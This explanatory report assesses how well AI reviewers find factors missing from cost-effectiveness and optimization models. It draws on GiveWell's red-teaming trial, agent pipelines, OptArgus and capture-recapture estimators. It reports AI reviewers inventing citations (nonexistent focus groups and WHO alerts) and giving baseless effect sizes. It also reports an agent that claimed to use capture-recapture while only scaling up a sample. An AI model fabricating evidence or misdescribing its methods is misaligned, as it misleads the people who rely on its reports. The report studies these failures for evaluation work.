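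That Alzheimer's diagram came from the same study as the one in the table, where GPT-4's rating was 0.98. When Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 three-quarters of the variable names, it scored zero at naming the rest, but it scored 0.80 when they also gave it the arrows between those variables. Only about three of the 11 variables were left to name, so such scores can vary widely. Still, the contrast suggests that success depends heavily on how much of the structure the language model is given and how strictly the researchers mark its answers.

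Later checks found that recitation varies by diagram and by system. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), GPT-5 nano recited the Asia diagram almost perfectly but few or none of the arrows in the other diagrams. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) found much higher recall of variable names for the Sachs diagram than for five others, which is a reason to discount the 0.95 above. However, *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) found that a language model helped no more with placing arrows on diagrams it could recognize more easily, though another language model scored how recognizable the diagrams were.

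It matters less in an audit than in a benchmark if a language model is repeating what it has read. If it suggests adding liver transplantation to a model because it has read a hundred liver models, the suggestion is still useful. But high scores on famous diagrams may not carry over to a programme that nobody has modelled before.

### Totals that nobody observes

Most cost-effectiveness models and Fermi estimates have no recorded outcome to compare with. Nobody has followed patients on semaglutide for 40 years. Deaths averted are the difference between deaths with a programme and deaths without it, and only one of these can be observed. There is also no record against which to check the 9,000 QALYs that Squiggle AI attributed to restoring Notre-Dame. An analyst can add discrepancy terms to such totals, but these express the analyst's judgement about the model's structure and don't test that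 structure.

An auditor can still check the model's individual parts. Life tables would show whether background mortality stays at 1.5% a year as patients age from 50 to 90. Patient records can even reveal a missing factor if they contain a category that the model lacks. For example, a registry of people with the same liver disease would include some transplant recipients, who fit none of the semaglutide model's seven states.

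Every number in the chlorination model could match the data even if the model omits a factor, so an auditor also has to look for quantities that the model implies but doesn't list. For example, if every household uses the chlorine, the dispensers will need refilling at a certain rate. Delivery records that show half that rate would expose the missing factor without a count of deaths.

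## How well do AI reviewers find missing factors?

An auditor who can't think of what a quantitative model lacks can get ideas from an AI reviewer (a language model asked to criticize the quantitative model). The reviewer draws on text about thousands of programmes, so it may suggest a factor that appears in neither the brief nor the data. It may also suggest many factors that don't matter.

### A trial on six health programmes

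GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial of AI reviewers on research that experienced people had built up over years. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and its cost-effectiveness models are important in deciding where the money goes. Its staff had found red teaming (deliberately looking for ways an analysis could be wrong) useful, but didn't have time to do it thoroughly for every programme. From May to September 2025, they tested whether AI systems could do some of the work.

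Their first attempts were simple. They gave an AI system the published research on a programme and asked for critiques. Many of the replies repeated concerns that the research already discussed, raised academic points with no bearing on cost-effectiveness, or exaggerated speculative risks. After some trial and error, the staff settled on three steps:

1. The Deep Research feature of ChatGPT 5 Pro writes a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic literature. Staff add their own published report and internal documents, such as grant approvals and transcripts of calls with experts.
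2. An AI system reads all of this and drafts 20 to 30 critiques without filtering them. It then checks whether the report already covers each one, judges how much each could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keeps the best 15.
3. Researchers who know the programme read the critiques and pick out those worth investigating.

The prompt lists six categories of critique, including implementation challenges and overlooked factors, and includes pointed questions, such as what someone from the target community would say about why the programme won't work. In experiments by Bond and colleagues, category names helped business students list more of their own objectives. But nobody has tested whether the categories in this prompt help, and GiveWell says in a forum post about the trial that it is uncertain which parts of the prompt produce the useful critiques.

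The staff tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and felt ChatGPT 5 Pro was the most consistently useful. They spent about 75 minutes on each programme, with 15 minutes for gathering documents and running the prompts and about an hour for reading the results.

This table counts the issues that researchers thought worth a closer look. The "already known" issues are those the staff had identified before but that did not appear in the documents they gave the AI system.

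| Programme | Critiques | New issues | Already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | About 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | About 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Seasonal malaria chemoprevention | Three runs, total not given | 0 | 3 |

GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the critiques were useful. This roughly matches the table, where the first five programmes had 14 useful issues among about 85 critiques (16%). Only six of the 85 (7%) were new to the staff.

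The higher figure is probably the better guide for someone auditing an AI-generated model. The eight issues were already known only because researchers had spent a long time on those five programmes, and nobody has spent that long on a newly generated model.

Neither percentage exactly measures the method's precision, because "worth investigating" is a weaker standard than "real and relevant". The water team, for example, doubted that any of its four issues would have a major impact. Some of the issues also concern the accuracy of numbers already in a model rather than missing factors.

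By December 2025, GiveWell staff thought around 30% of critiques were relevant, mainly because newer AI systems invented fewer details and understood the research better. GiveWell calls this a rough guess and had not repeated the test systematically. If it is right, a researcher now reads about three critiques to find a useful one, down from about seven. People still have to read them all because the AI systems were not helpful for filtering their own results.

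### What the AI reviewers noticed

The new issue for bed nets was housing. Malaria has declined where people received nets, but houses may also have improved over the same years and kept out some mosquitoes. If so, part of the benefit attributed to nets came from better housing. This is the same problem as with soap in the earlier regression example.

The staff found the point plausible but less simple than the critique suggested. A net might prevent more bites in a poor house (from 12 a night to 3, say), or it might give complete protection in a good one (from 3 to none). They worry more broadly that conditions are moving away from those in the trials. Many of the model's numbers come from a meta-analysis of 23 studies, 18 of which took place before 2000. Since then, mosquito species have changed in some places, and electric light keeps people up later. The staff plan to check whether the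 model's general adjustment for such differences is large enough.

For malnutrition, the AI reviewer raised regression to the mean. A child's measured weight varies with hydration, time of day and weighing errors. Programmes admit children when their measurements are at their worst, so many would weigh more at the next measurement even without treatment. A model that counts the whole gain between admission and discharge as an effect of treatment will therefore overstate that effect.

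GiveWell agrees that this probably inflates its estimate. However, its model also leaves out some benefits of treatment, including antibiotics, micronutrients and medical referrals. The omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, so correcting only one could make it less accurate.

The new issue for chlorination was turbid water. Floods wash soil and farm runoff into water supplies, and the suspended particles make chlorine less effective. The AI reviewer added that none of the trials that measured deaths took place in a severe flood year. The staff found support in the literature for the link between floods, particles and chlorine, but have not verified the claim about the trials. In the invented chlorination model, turbidity would be another missing multiplier.

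The same review described a dependence that the staff already knew about but their models ignore. The models treat chlorine in the water as either present or absent, but the dose matters too. It affects how well the chlorine works, since half a milligram per litre can kill as many germs in 60 minutes as one milligram does in 30. It also affects how many families use the chlorine, since people dislike the taste of stronger doses.

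One of the new syphilis issues was false positives, which could matter but which the models don't represent explicitly. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 pregnant women, 2% of whom have syphilis, with a test that finds every infection but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy women. The test will correctly identify 20 women and wrongly flag 49. More than two-thirds of the women treated won't need it, and a model without false positives will leave out the cost of their treatment and the stigma of a wrong diagnosis.

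### Invented evidence for plausible concerns

The AI reviewers often supported a reasonable point with evidence that doesn't exist. One critique warned that free chlorine dispensers might weaken local officials' incentive to invest in piped water, citing focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. When the staff followed up, the AI system could not substantiate the claim, and the staff found no such groups in a quick search. A warning about poor-quality syphilis drugs cited World Health Organization procurement alerts that also appear to be invented.

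Both concerns were worth pursuing even though the citations for them were false. GiveWell thinks that if dispensers delayed piped water by even two years, the harm to people's welfare could be substantial, and it plans to ask local officials and experts about this. It also concluded that it had spent too little time on drug quality, given that it had directed almost $30 million to syphilis programmes. An auditor who rejected every critique with a false citation would have dismissed both concerns. It would also be a mistake to add a factor to the model using the AI reviewer's estimate of its size. The critiques often predicted effects such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness with no solid basis, perhaps because the AI systems could not work with spreadsheets that spread one calculation over many sheets.

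A staff member reports on the forum that asking for heavy citations in the first prompt led to worse critiques, presumably because the prompt had too many instructions. The staff got better results by waiting until a critique looked credible and then asking for its sources in the same chat. The staff member expected newer systems to be better at handling both requests at once.

AI reviewers also often misunderstood the model, for example by criticizing a data source that it doesn't use. A researcher who knows the model can dismiss such a critique in seconds, but someone who received the model from an AI system an hour ago would have to check the formulas first. The 75 minutes may therefore be an underestimate for unfamiliar models.

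### How many omissions did they miss?

The share of useful critiques is weak evidence of recall, the share of real omissions that the AI reviewers found. Measuring recall requires a list of real omissions, and the trial came closest to having one for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, a programme in which health workers give children antimalarial drugs during the months when malaria spreads most. During the trial, another team at GiveWell spent several weeks red teaming the programme's monitoring, implementation and costs.

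The AI reviewers raised some of the same concerns about monitoring without seeing the team's work. For example, a health worker watches each child take the first of three daily doses, but parents give the other two at home. The model reduces its estimate by 6% for missed doses. An AI reviewer suggested checking this figure with blood samples instead of relying on parents' reports, which the staff already planned to consider. By August 2026, GiveWell was funding such blood tests in Burkina Faso.

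Another concern was the number of children in each area. If health workers treat 90 children in an area with an estimated 100, coverage appears to be 90%, but it is only 75% if the area actually has 120.

These matches show that AI reviewers can find problems that took people weeks to find. Their recall is unknown, because the published account doesn't give the number of issues the human team found or how many of those the AI reviewers also raised. Ten matches would be an excellent result if the team had found 12 issues, but a poor one if it had found 50. A comparison with the team's list would also miss any problems that both people and AI systems tend to overlook.

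The 11 known issues in the table have the same limitation. GiveWell takes them as a sign that AI reviewers can catch real problems, which seems fair. A reader on the forum objected that the AI systems might have been repeating GiveWell's own public remarks, but a staff member replied that the issues appeared in neither the documents supplied nor GiveWell's public writing on those topics. However, the trial lacks a count of the known issues that the AI reviewers missed. Other organizations could get this count with little effort by listing every known issue that the documents omit before they run the AI reviewer, then checking how many it finds.

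A detail from the syphilis review suggests that recall was far from complete. The AI-written literature overview included studies the staff had not come across, but when they later did their own review, they found others that the AI system had missed.

### Where AI reviewers helped most

AI reviewers helped the staff most on programmes with a large academic literature that the staff had not yet read in full, such as syphilis treatment. They added little on bed nets, which the staff had already studied thoroughly. They also did less well on malaria vaccines, a newer subject with fewer publications. On the forum, a GiveWell staff member agreed with a reader who compared the method to a powerful search engine. The AI system searches the literature and looks for ways the report differs from it.

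The counts in the table fit this pattern only loosely, with two new issues for syphilis and one each for bed nets and vaccines. Still, the explanation makes sense, and it suggests that AI reviewers can help with ordinary AI-generated models, because a quick model of a well-studied programme leaves a lot of published research to compare it with. They may help less with an untried programme, since the important factors may not be in the literature.

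The same staff member says the trial also lacked a rigorous comparison between what the 75 minutes produced and what researchers would have found by spending that time on the literature themselves. The staff member felt that AI reviewers were worth the time for syphilis and family planning but not for bed nets or vaccinations, and expected a first pass by an AI reviewer to be worthwhile in almost all areas by the end of 2026.

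Progress since then seems slower than that. In a podcast recorded on August 21, 2026, GiveWell says an AI model, with human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models that staff previously had to find through tedious review. GiveWell reports "more limited success" using AI to find weaknesses in its research. Finding a missing factor is usually part of validation, whereas catching spreadsheet errors is verification.

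### A pipeline of several agents

*GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026) argues that the trial's weaknesses came from giving one AI system all the material and asking for everything at once. Its author, who doesn't work for the charity evaluator, built an alternative that passes the work through six stages:

1. A decomposer splits the review into separate topics.
2. Investigators each take one topic and propose critiques. Each gets a short file that sets out the data and adjustments already in the model, along with points it shouldn't reopen.
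3. A verifier looks for real evidence for each critique.
4. A quantifier runs code on the actual cost-effectiveness spreadsheet to see how far the result moves when a parameter changes.
5. A pair of agents argue for and against each critique.
6. A synthesizer writes the report.

Proposing a critique is separate from finding evidence for it, to prevent fabrications like the invented focus groups. An investigator that doesn't have to cite anything doesn't need to make up a source. The quantifier replaces guesses such as 15–25% with a calculation that a reader can check, but it can only change parameters that are already in the spreadsheet. If a factor has no cell, someone must first decide which existing number it would affect and by how much.

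The author tried the pipeline on water chlorination for about $30. Of the 31 critiques it produced, 30 passed the verifier and 28 (about 90%) also survived the argument stage. The author reports no invented citations.

The 90% and the 15% are not comparable because researchers who knew the programme rejected 85% of the critiques in the original trial, whereas the pipeline's own agents decided which of its critiques to keep. The author warns that the high rate may mean the filters are too permissive, and a later run gives some reason to think so. When the author ran the pipeline on bed nets, every critique passed, even though staff had found that AI reviewers rarely raised anything new on that topic.

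The author classed four of the chlorination findings as critical:

- *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that resists chlorine
- differences in vulnerability between age groups
- a decline in people's use of chlorine over time
- gaps in how the model handles seasonal transmission

Falling use could easily change a decision. Suppose half of families use the chlorine in the first year, and this share drops by ten percentage points each year. Average use over five years is 30%, so a model that assumes a constant 50% overstates the deaths averted by two-thirds.

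At least one of the four factors was not new. The original trial's AI reviewer had also raised *Cryptosporidium*, though without a verified source or a link to a number in the model. The pipeline provided better evidence for this factor, which saves the researcher a search but doesn't improve recall.

Splitting the work could reduce recall for some omissions. An investigator told not to reopen a topic won't notice a gap in it, and a dependence between two topics may fall outside every investigator's file. The author hasn't tested for either problem.

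GiveWell at first tentatively suspected that more complex designs would bring only marginal gains, but it has since built a multi-agent system. Most of the agents play different critical personas, and a few quality-control stages follow. In a reply to the pipeline's author, a GiveWell staff member says the system "performs better" than the method in the trial. GiveWell has not published the system's results, so it is unclear whether "better" means fewer useless critiques, more new issues, or both.

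### Specialist auditors for optimization models

The figures for optimization are more reliable, because experts can check a generated model against its brief and label the errors. For the OptArgus project, Li and colleagues had experts examine the output of 13 AI systems. Some systems had structural errors in up to 31.1% of the cases where the optimal value was right.

OptArgus divides the audit among four specialist agents:

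- The objective specialist checks that the model minimizes or maximizes the right quantity and that no term is missing from it.
- The variable specialist checks that the model contains the right decisions and restricts them properly, for example to whole numbers.
- The constraint specialist looks for rules in the brief that the model omits or weakens.
- The implementation specialist checks that the solver code contains everything in the mathematics.

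Another agent, the conductor, reads the case and decides which specialists it needs. If one specialist's finding depends on another's area, the conductor asks for a second opinion. A program then removes duplicates and warnings that follow from a more basic error, and ranks the rest by fixed rules. If no findings remain, OptArgus reports nothing.

To catch an omission, a specialist has to work out what the model should contain. The agents therefore list both the elements they expect from the brief and the elements in the model. An expected element with no counterpart in the model is a possible omission. The agents choose from a catalogue of 83 error types, 31 of which concern constraints.

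Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single agent that had the same catalogue and the same material but did the whole audit in one pass. Both used the AI system DeepSeek-V3.2. The comparison covered 484 correct models, 1,266 models with one planted error each, and 6,292 real outputs from AI systems. For the real outputs, the table gives F1 scores:

| Measure | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
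| Correct models with a false alarm | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| Planted errors: first finding in the right category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors: first finding of the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Real outputs: F1 for detecting any error | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Real outputs: F1 for constraint errors | 0.504 | 0.579 |
| Real outputs: F1 for implementation errors | 0.294 | 0.431 |

OptArgus improves on the single agent mainly by raising fewer false alarms, so an auditor would waste far less time on sound models. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 models, 200 of which contain an error like the planted ones. The single agent would put about 145 of the faulty models in the right category and raise false alarms on about 414 sound ones. OptArgus would put about 153 in the right category and raise about 118 false alarms.

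The F1 scores are too low for an auditor to assume that a model has no faults when OptArgus reports none. An F1 of 0.617 could mean that OptArgus finds half of the faulty models with about 80% precision, or 80% of them with about 50% precision. The constraint score also combines missing and incorrect constraints, so it doesn't measure how often OptArgus detects omissions alone.

Even so, OptArgus can check for missing constraints without a human formulation, which the falsification battery needed. A language model that reads the brief can detect that the bakery model omits the oven's limit of 120 loaves, though it also raises some false alarms. The two methods could be combined, with OptArgus flagging a possible missing constraint and a solver checking whether the model permits a plan that violates it.

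OptArgus, like the other methods that start from the brief, mainly finds dropped requirements, while the trial on health programmes dealt mostly with absent factors.

### Does the design matter more than the AI system?

The pipeline's author believes that how an auditor frames the question matters much more than which AI system is used. When a reader pointed out that the pipeline used Claude while the original trial used GPT, the author replied that any decent system would have given the same result, but did not test this by running the pipeline on another system. The judge also changed, from human researchers to the pipeline's own agents, so comparing the two success rates doesn't show how much of the difference came from the design.

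OptArgus is a much better test of whether design matters, because both designs used the same AI system, catalogue and scoring. It shows that design does make a difference. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-Max-Preview instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, OptArgus again did better, though its lead in naming the exact type of error was small.

That supports the claim that design matters, but not the claim that it matters more than the choice of AI system. In AbsenceBench, changing the design by marking each deletion improved Claude's results, but the gap between the best and worst AI systems was more than three times as large as that gain. The gap exaggerates the choice an auditor faces, because it includes some weak systems that no auditor would choose today. The staff's impression that useful critiques rose from 15% to 30% within months, if correct, also suggests that better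 AI systems help.

One way to settle the question for missing factors would be to run the original prompt and the multi-agent pipeline on both GPT and Claude, then give all the critiques to the same researchers without telling them which model and method produced each one. At the original trial's pace of about four minutes per critique, they would need around six hours to read the output for one programme.

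## How can an auditor estimate what nobody has found?

A reviewer's list of five missing factors doesn't show whether one more remains or fifty. GiveWell's trial did not answer this question, because nobody counted what the AI reviewers had missed. An auditor can estimate how many remain by comparing lists that reviewers made independently, or by deliberately omitting factors from a model and counting how many of them a reviewer finds. Comparing lists also turns up missing factors directly, so it makes sense to start there.

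### Where to get a second list

An auditor can compare the finished model's list of factors with a checklist for the subject, a published model of the same problem, or new drafts that an AI system makes from the same brief.

A checklist for health programmes would probably include a question about how many people use the product, which would expose the gap in the chlorination model. Broad questions seem to work better than narrow ones. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split past reviews of machine-learning papers into single criticisms, then grouped similar ones to make checklists ranging from 50 broad questions to 6,000 narrow ones. They gave a language model a paper and a checklist, and counted how many of 32 criticisms by human reviewers it also raised. The model raised 97% of them with 50 questions, 56% with 1,000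 and 22% with 6,000. The sample is small, and a vague criticism may be easier to match than a specific one. But Bond and colleagues also found that category names helped students list their objectives more than examples did.

A published model can serve as a reference if it covers the same problem. For example, comparing the semaglutide model with a model of the same liver disease that included a transplantation state would have revealed that this state was missing. Roy (2025), in *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process*, tested an automated version of this idea. A program searches a library of 500 solved problems for those whose descriptions most resemble the new brief and gives them to a language model as examples. With these examples, the accuracy of Qwen 3 30B rose from 40% to 72% on a benchmark of short problems and from 32% to 56%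 on a harder one. However, a language model wrote the library, and Roy checked that the solutions ran but did not have experts confirm that they were correct. Comparing a model with a reference will not reveal a factor that both omit.

The auditor has an AI system build the model again several times, without showing it the earlier versions, and lists every factor that appears in any draft. If the system includes a factor in a share *q* of its drafts, the chance that *k* separate drafts all omit it is (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* = 0.3, this is 17% for five drafts and 3% for ten. With *q* = 0.01, ten drafts still have a 90% chance of omitting the factor. Repeated drafting therefore recovers factors that the system includes some of the time, such as the health states that appeared in only some of the hepatitis C designs, but does little to find those it hardly ever includes.

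### Recognizing a standard problem

Specialists often leave constraints out of a brief because everyone in their field takes them for granted. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a brief that gives the capacity of each canal connecting nine reservoirs and asks how much water can travel from Reservoir 0 to Reservoir 8 in a day. An AI-generated model included every canal's capacity but omitted flow balance, the rule that the water entering each reservoir along the way must equal the water leaving it.

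Suppose a canal with a capacity of 10 runs from the source to a middle reservoir, and a canal with a capacity of 4 runs from there to the destination. A model that maximizes the water leaving the source gives 10 if it omits the flow-balance rule and 4 if it includes it. The rule contains no number, so checking for unused numbers in the brief would not find the omission.

GPT-4o mini also left out flow balance at first, but it could identify the brief as a maximum flow problem, a standard type in operations research. When the team asked it to write out the standard model for that type, it included the missing rule. The language model already had the knowledge and needed a prompt that brought it out. Opt-Verifier turns this into a procedure:

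1. A language model reads the brief and describes the problem's general type (maximum flow), its variant (one commodity) and its detailed constraints, including unstated ones.
2. It writes the optimization model with this description as a guide.
3. One agent translates the finished mathematics back into a description of the same kind, and another compares the two descriptions. A constraint that appears only in the description of the brief is a likely omission.
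4. A solver finds the best plan. One agent explains the plan in plain English, and another checks whether it makes sense. Without flow balance, every canal runs full, so more water enters some reservoirs than leaves them.
5. Another agent revises the model to fix the problems found.

This table compares Opt-Verifier with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Both used GPT-4o mini, and the figures are the share of problems with the correct answer:

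| Type of problem | Step-by-step prompt | Opt-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a diet | 27% | 82% |
| Transporting goods | 24% | 71% |
| Maximum flow | 16% | 56% |
| Routing with limited capacity | 5% | 49% |
| Choosing sites for facilities | 81% | 94% |

The gains are large, but they come partly from correcting other errors. A separate test on real mistakes by AI systems is more informative about constraints. In that test, comparing the two descriptions caught 67% of constraint errors with 75% precision, and checking the plan caught 79% with 80% precision. These figures combine missing and incorrect constraints.

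### When the problem is new

A checklist contains only factors that somebody has thought of. Suppose a charity tries a chlorine dispenser with a solar-powered pump. A checklist from older programmes would cover household use, taste and refilling, but probably not the days when clouds stop the pump. Reference models have the same weakness. Roy's method assumes that problems with similar descriptions have similar structures, but a new programme can be described much like an old one and still differ in structure.

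A checklist can also narrow what reviewers look for. In the peer-review study, Liu and colleagues measured this effect on the scores that reviewers give to papers. If *V* is the variance between reviewers and *B* is the bias that they all share, the expected squared error of the average score from *k* reviewers is

*V*/*k* + *B*²

Adding reviewers reduces the variance term but doesn't change the bias. In a simulation with AI reviewers, a checklist of 100 questions reduced a single reviewer's error from 0.82 to 0.21, because the checklist made reviewers much more alike. It also introduced a small bias, so its advantage shrank as the group grew. With ten reviewers, the error was about 0.08 either way. On papers from another conference, five reviewers did as well without a checklist as with one.

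Most audits have only one or two reviewers, which favours using a checklist. When the problem is new, reviewers should write their own lists first, because an existing checklist won't cover what is new about it.

### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose reviewer A lists 12 real factors that a model lacks, and reviewer B, working separately, lists 10. Six factors are on both lists, so B found half of A's factors. If B also found half of all the missing factors, B's 10 are half of the total, which is 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain unfound.

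Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see what share of a new catch has marks. If the lists contain *a* and *b* factors and share *m*, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab*/*m*

The formula fails if the lists have nothing in common, because *m* is then zero. A version by the statistician Chapman avoids this and is less biased when the counts are small:

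*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

It gives 19.4 in this example. Either way, the auditor learns roughly how many factors remain, but not which ones or whether they matter.

### More than two reviewers

With several reviewers, an auditor can use an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao. It depends on how many factors only one reviewer found (*f*₁) and how many exactly two found (*f*₂). If *k* reviewers found *D* different factors in total, the estimate is

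*N* = *D* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1))

Suppose five reviewers find 18 factors, including eight that only one reviewer found and four that exactly two found. The estimated total is 18 + 0.8 × 56/10, or about 22.5, so four or five factors remain to be found. If only two of the 18 had been found by a single reviewer, the estimate would be 18.2, because reviewers who keep finding the same factors have probably missed few. A large number of factors found by only one reviewer suggests that another reviewer would find more.

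Liu and colleagues applied the estimator to reviews of 298 papers from a machine-learning conference, most of which had seven or eight reviewers. The reviewers of each paper raised 27 different issues on average, and 81% of issues came from only one reviewer. For a typical paper, the estimated total, including issues no reviewer raised, was about 90.

That total of 90 covers only issues that more reviewers of the same kind would eventually raise. An estimate of omitted factors has the same limit, so it is least useful for factors that a whole profession tends to overlook.

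An auditor who delegates the calculation to an AI system should ask to see the counts behind it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that was told to use capture-recapture to estimate how many useful documents some collections contained. The agent named the method in its answer but had only scaled up from a small sample. It put one collection at 100 documents. A later calculation used a simpler form of Chao's estimator. Of the 391 documents seen, 336 were seen once and 51 twice, which gave an estimate of 391 + 336²/(2 × 51), or about 1,498.

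### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested it on software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight professionals from a NASA centre had searched each document separately, and the researchers combined their results into every possible team.

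The median estimate from the standard two-list method was 45% too low for teams of two inspectors and 34% too low for teams of three. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommend the jackknife, an estimator that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Chao's estimators were often closer to the truth but occasionally far too high. Briand and colleagues also tried scaling up the low estimates in line with past errors, but this failed for two or three inspectors because the error varied too much between documents.

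An estimate that is too low can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, describe a document with 30 defects, of which inspectors have found 20. The organization inspects again if the share found is below 57%. An estimate of 24 defects implies that the inspectors found 83%, when they really found 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the error doesn't change the decision. In simulations of two-person inspections, Chapman's formula gave better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting again.

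If the organization used a looser rule of 80%, the document would wrongly pass with the same estimate. An auditor probably needs a strict rule, since a single missing factor can reverse a model's recommendation.

The researchers already knew about all the defects in these tests. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used naturally occurring defects in documents from a student project. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they still helped show whether another inspection was necessary.

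### Which way the estimate goes wrong

The two-list formula assumes that the reviewers work independently, that every missing factor is equally easy to find, and that the auditor can tell when two reviewers mean the same factor. It also assumes that every factor on the lists is real. This table shows what happens when these assumptions fail:

| Problem | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| The reviewers share blind spots | Too low |
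| Some factors are much easier to think of than others | Too low |
| One reviewer sees the other's list | Too low |
| The auditor treats two different factors as the same | Too low |
| The reviewers divide the topics between them | Too high |
| The auditor treats one factor as two because the wording differs | Too high |
| One list contains factors that aren't real or relevant | Too high |

The estimate can be much too low when some factors are harder to find than others. Suppose a model lacks 20 factors, and each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding each of ten obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of ten obscure ones. On average, each reviewer finds 10 factors, and 8.2 are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 10/8.2, or about 12, and the reviewers have together found 11.8. The audit looks almost complete, but 8.2 factors remain, nearly all of them obscure.

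False items, by contrast, raise the estimate, so an auditor has to remove them before counting. If A's list also contained three factors that don't affect the result, the formula would give 15 × 10/6 = 25 instead of 20. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), the effect of misidentification on such estimates is well known in ecology. It would be severe with AI reviewers, since researchers judged most of the critiques in GiveWell's trial not worth pursuing. Human lists need checking too. In the peer-review study, the paper itself contradicted 18% of reviewers' concrete criticisms, although some authors may have added the missing material after the review.

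### Do AI systems miss the same things?

Running two AI reviewers costs little, and neither has access to the other's list unless someone provides it. They may still miss the same factors, because they were trained on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two systems chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 systems on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 systems on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

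Systems from the same company agreed more often, but only by two to seven percentage points after controlling for other characteristics. More accurate systems also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If that trend has continued, today's systems share more of their remaining errors than those in the study did.

A badly worded question can lead any system to the same wrong answer, which is different from systems failing to think of the same factor. Evidence from open-ended tasks is more relevant to listing factors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of creative tasks in which AI responses resembled one another much more than people's responses did.

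Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI systems accept the same false statement. It applies equally to omissions. If reviewers A and B miss shares *p* and *q* of the missing factors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose a model lacks 20 factors and each reviewer finds 12 of them. This table shows the average result for three correlations. It uses the two-list formula, and the values of 0.26 and 0.36 come from the experiments described below:

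| Correlation | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated to remain | Really remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.26 | 8.4 | 15.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.36 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

Even a moderate correlation does harm in two ways. More factors remain, and the estimate of how many remain falls.

### Different suppliers, prompts and personas

Using AI systems from different suppliers, the obvious remedy, may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested it with 15 open systems from five families, using simple classifiers that predict which statements are true from each system's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both systems accepted was only slightly lower for different-family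 pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, the correlation was also lower for different-family pairs, but the share was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The benefit is so small because, in the formula, part of the overlap comes from each system's own error rate, which a different supplier doesn't reduce. In the table above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 adds only half a factor to the number found. A more accurate reviewer may help more than a less correlated one. Adding many reviewers also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that nine leading AI judges together provide about as much independent information as two.

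The evidence on prompts is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not restore variety to a single system's output. But GPT-5 included every constraint in the aircraft-landing problem under some prompts and not others, and naming the problem type recovered flow balance. A prompt can bring out knowledge that a system has but didn't use, though it can't supply a factor that the system doesn't connect with the problem.

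Personas are a kind of prompt, so they probably have the same limits. Telling each AI reviewer to cover a different topic should reduce the overlap more reliably. However, it makes the capture-recapture estimate too high, because the reviewers no longer search for the same factors. An auditor can avoid this by first having two reviewers examine the whole model, then making the estimate, and then assigning separate topics to find more omitted factors.

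A person who knows the programme may be a better partner for an AI reviewer than another AI system, because the person's blind spots are less likely to come from the text the reviewer was trained on.

### Planting omissions

An auditor can measure a reviewer's recall without a second reviewer by removing factors from sound models and counting how many the reviewer notices. If the reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted omissions, the measured recall is 70%.

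Some of the models should be decoys with nothing removed. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a high score by calling every model incomplete. In the test of Opt-Verifier, for example, the team used 30 correct models and nine faulty versions of each, which it made by deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. A checker that called all 300 models faulty would have had a precision of 90%, so the reported precision of 83% to 93% is hard to interpret.

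A test for an AI reviewer could go as follows:

1. Collect 40 models that experts consider complete enough for their purpose, and have the experts list the factors in each.
2. Remove one important factor from each of 20 models, together with every input, label, formula and note that refers to it. To imitate a dropped requirement, leave the factor in the brief. To imitate an absent factor, remove it from the brief too.
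3. Keep the other 20 models as decoys, and run them all again so that every file has fresh results.
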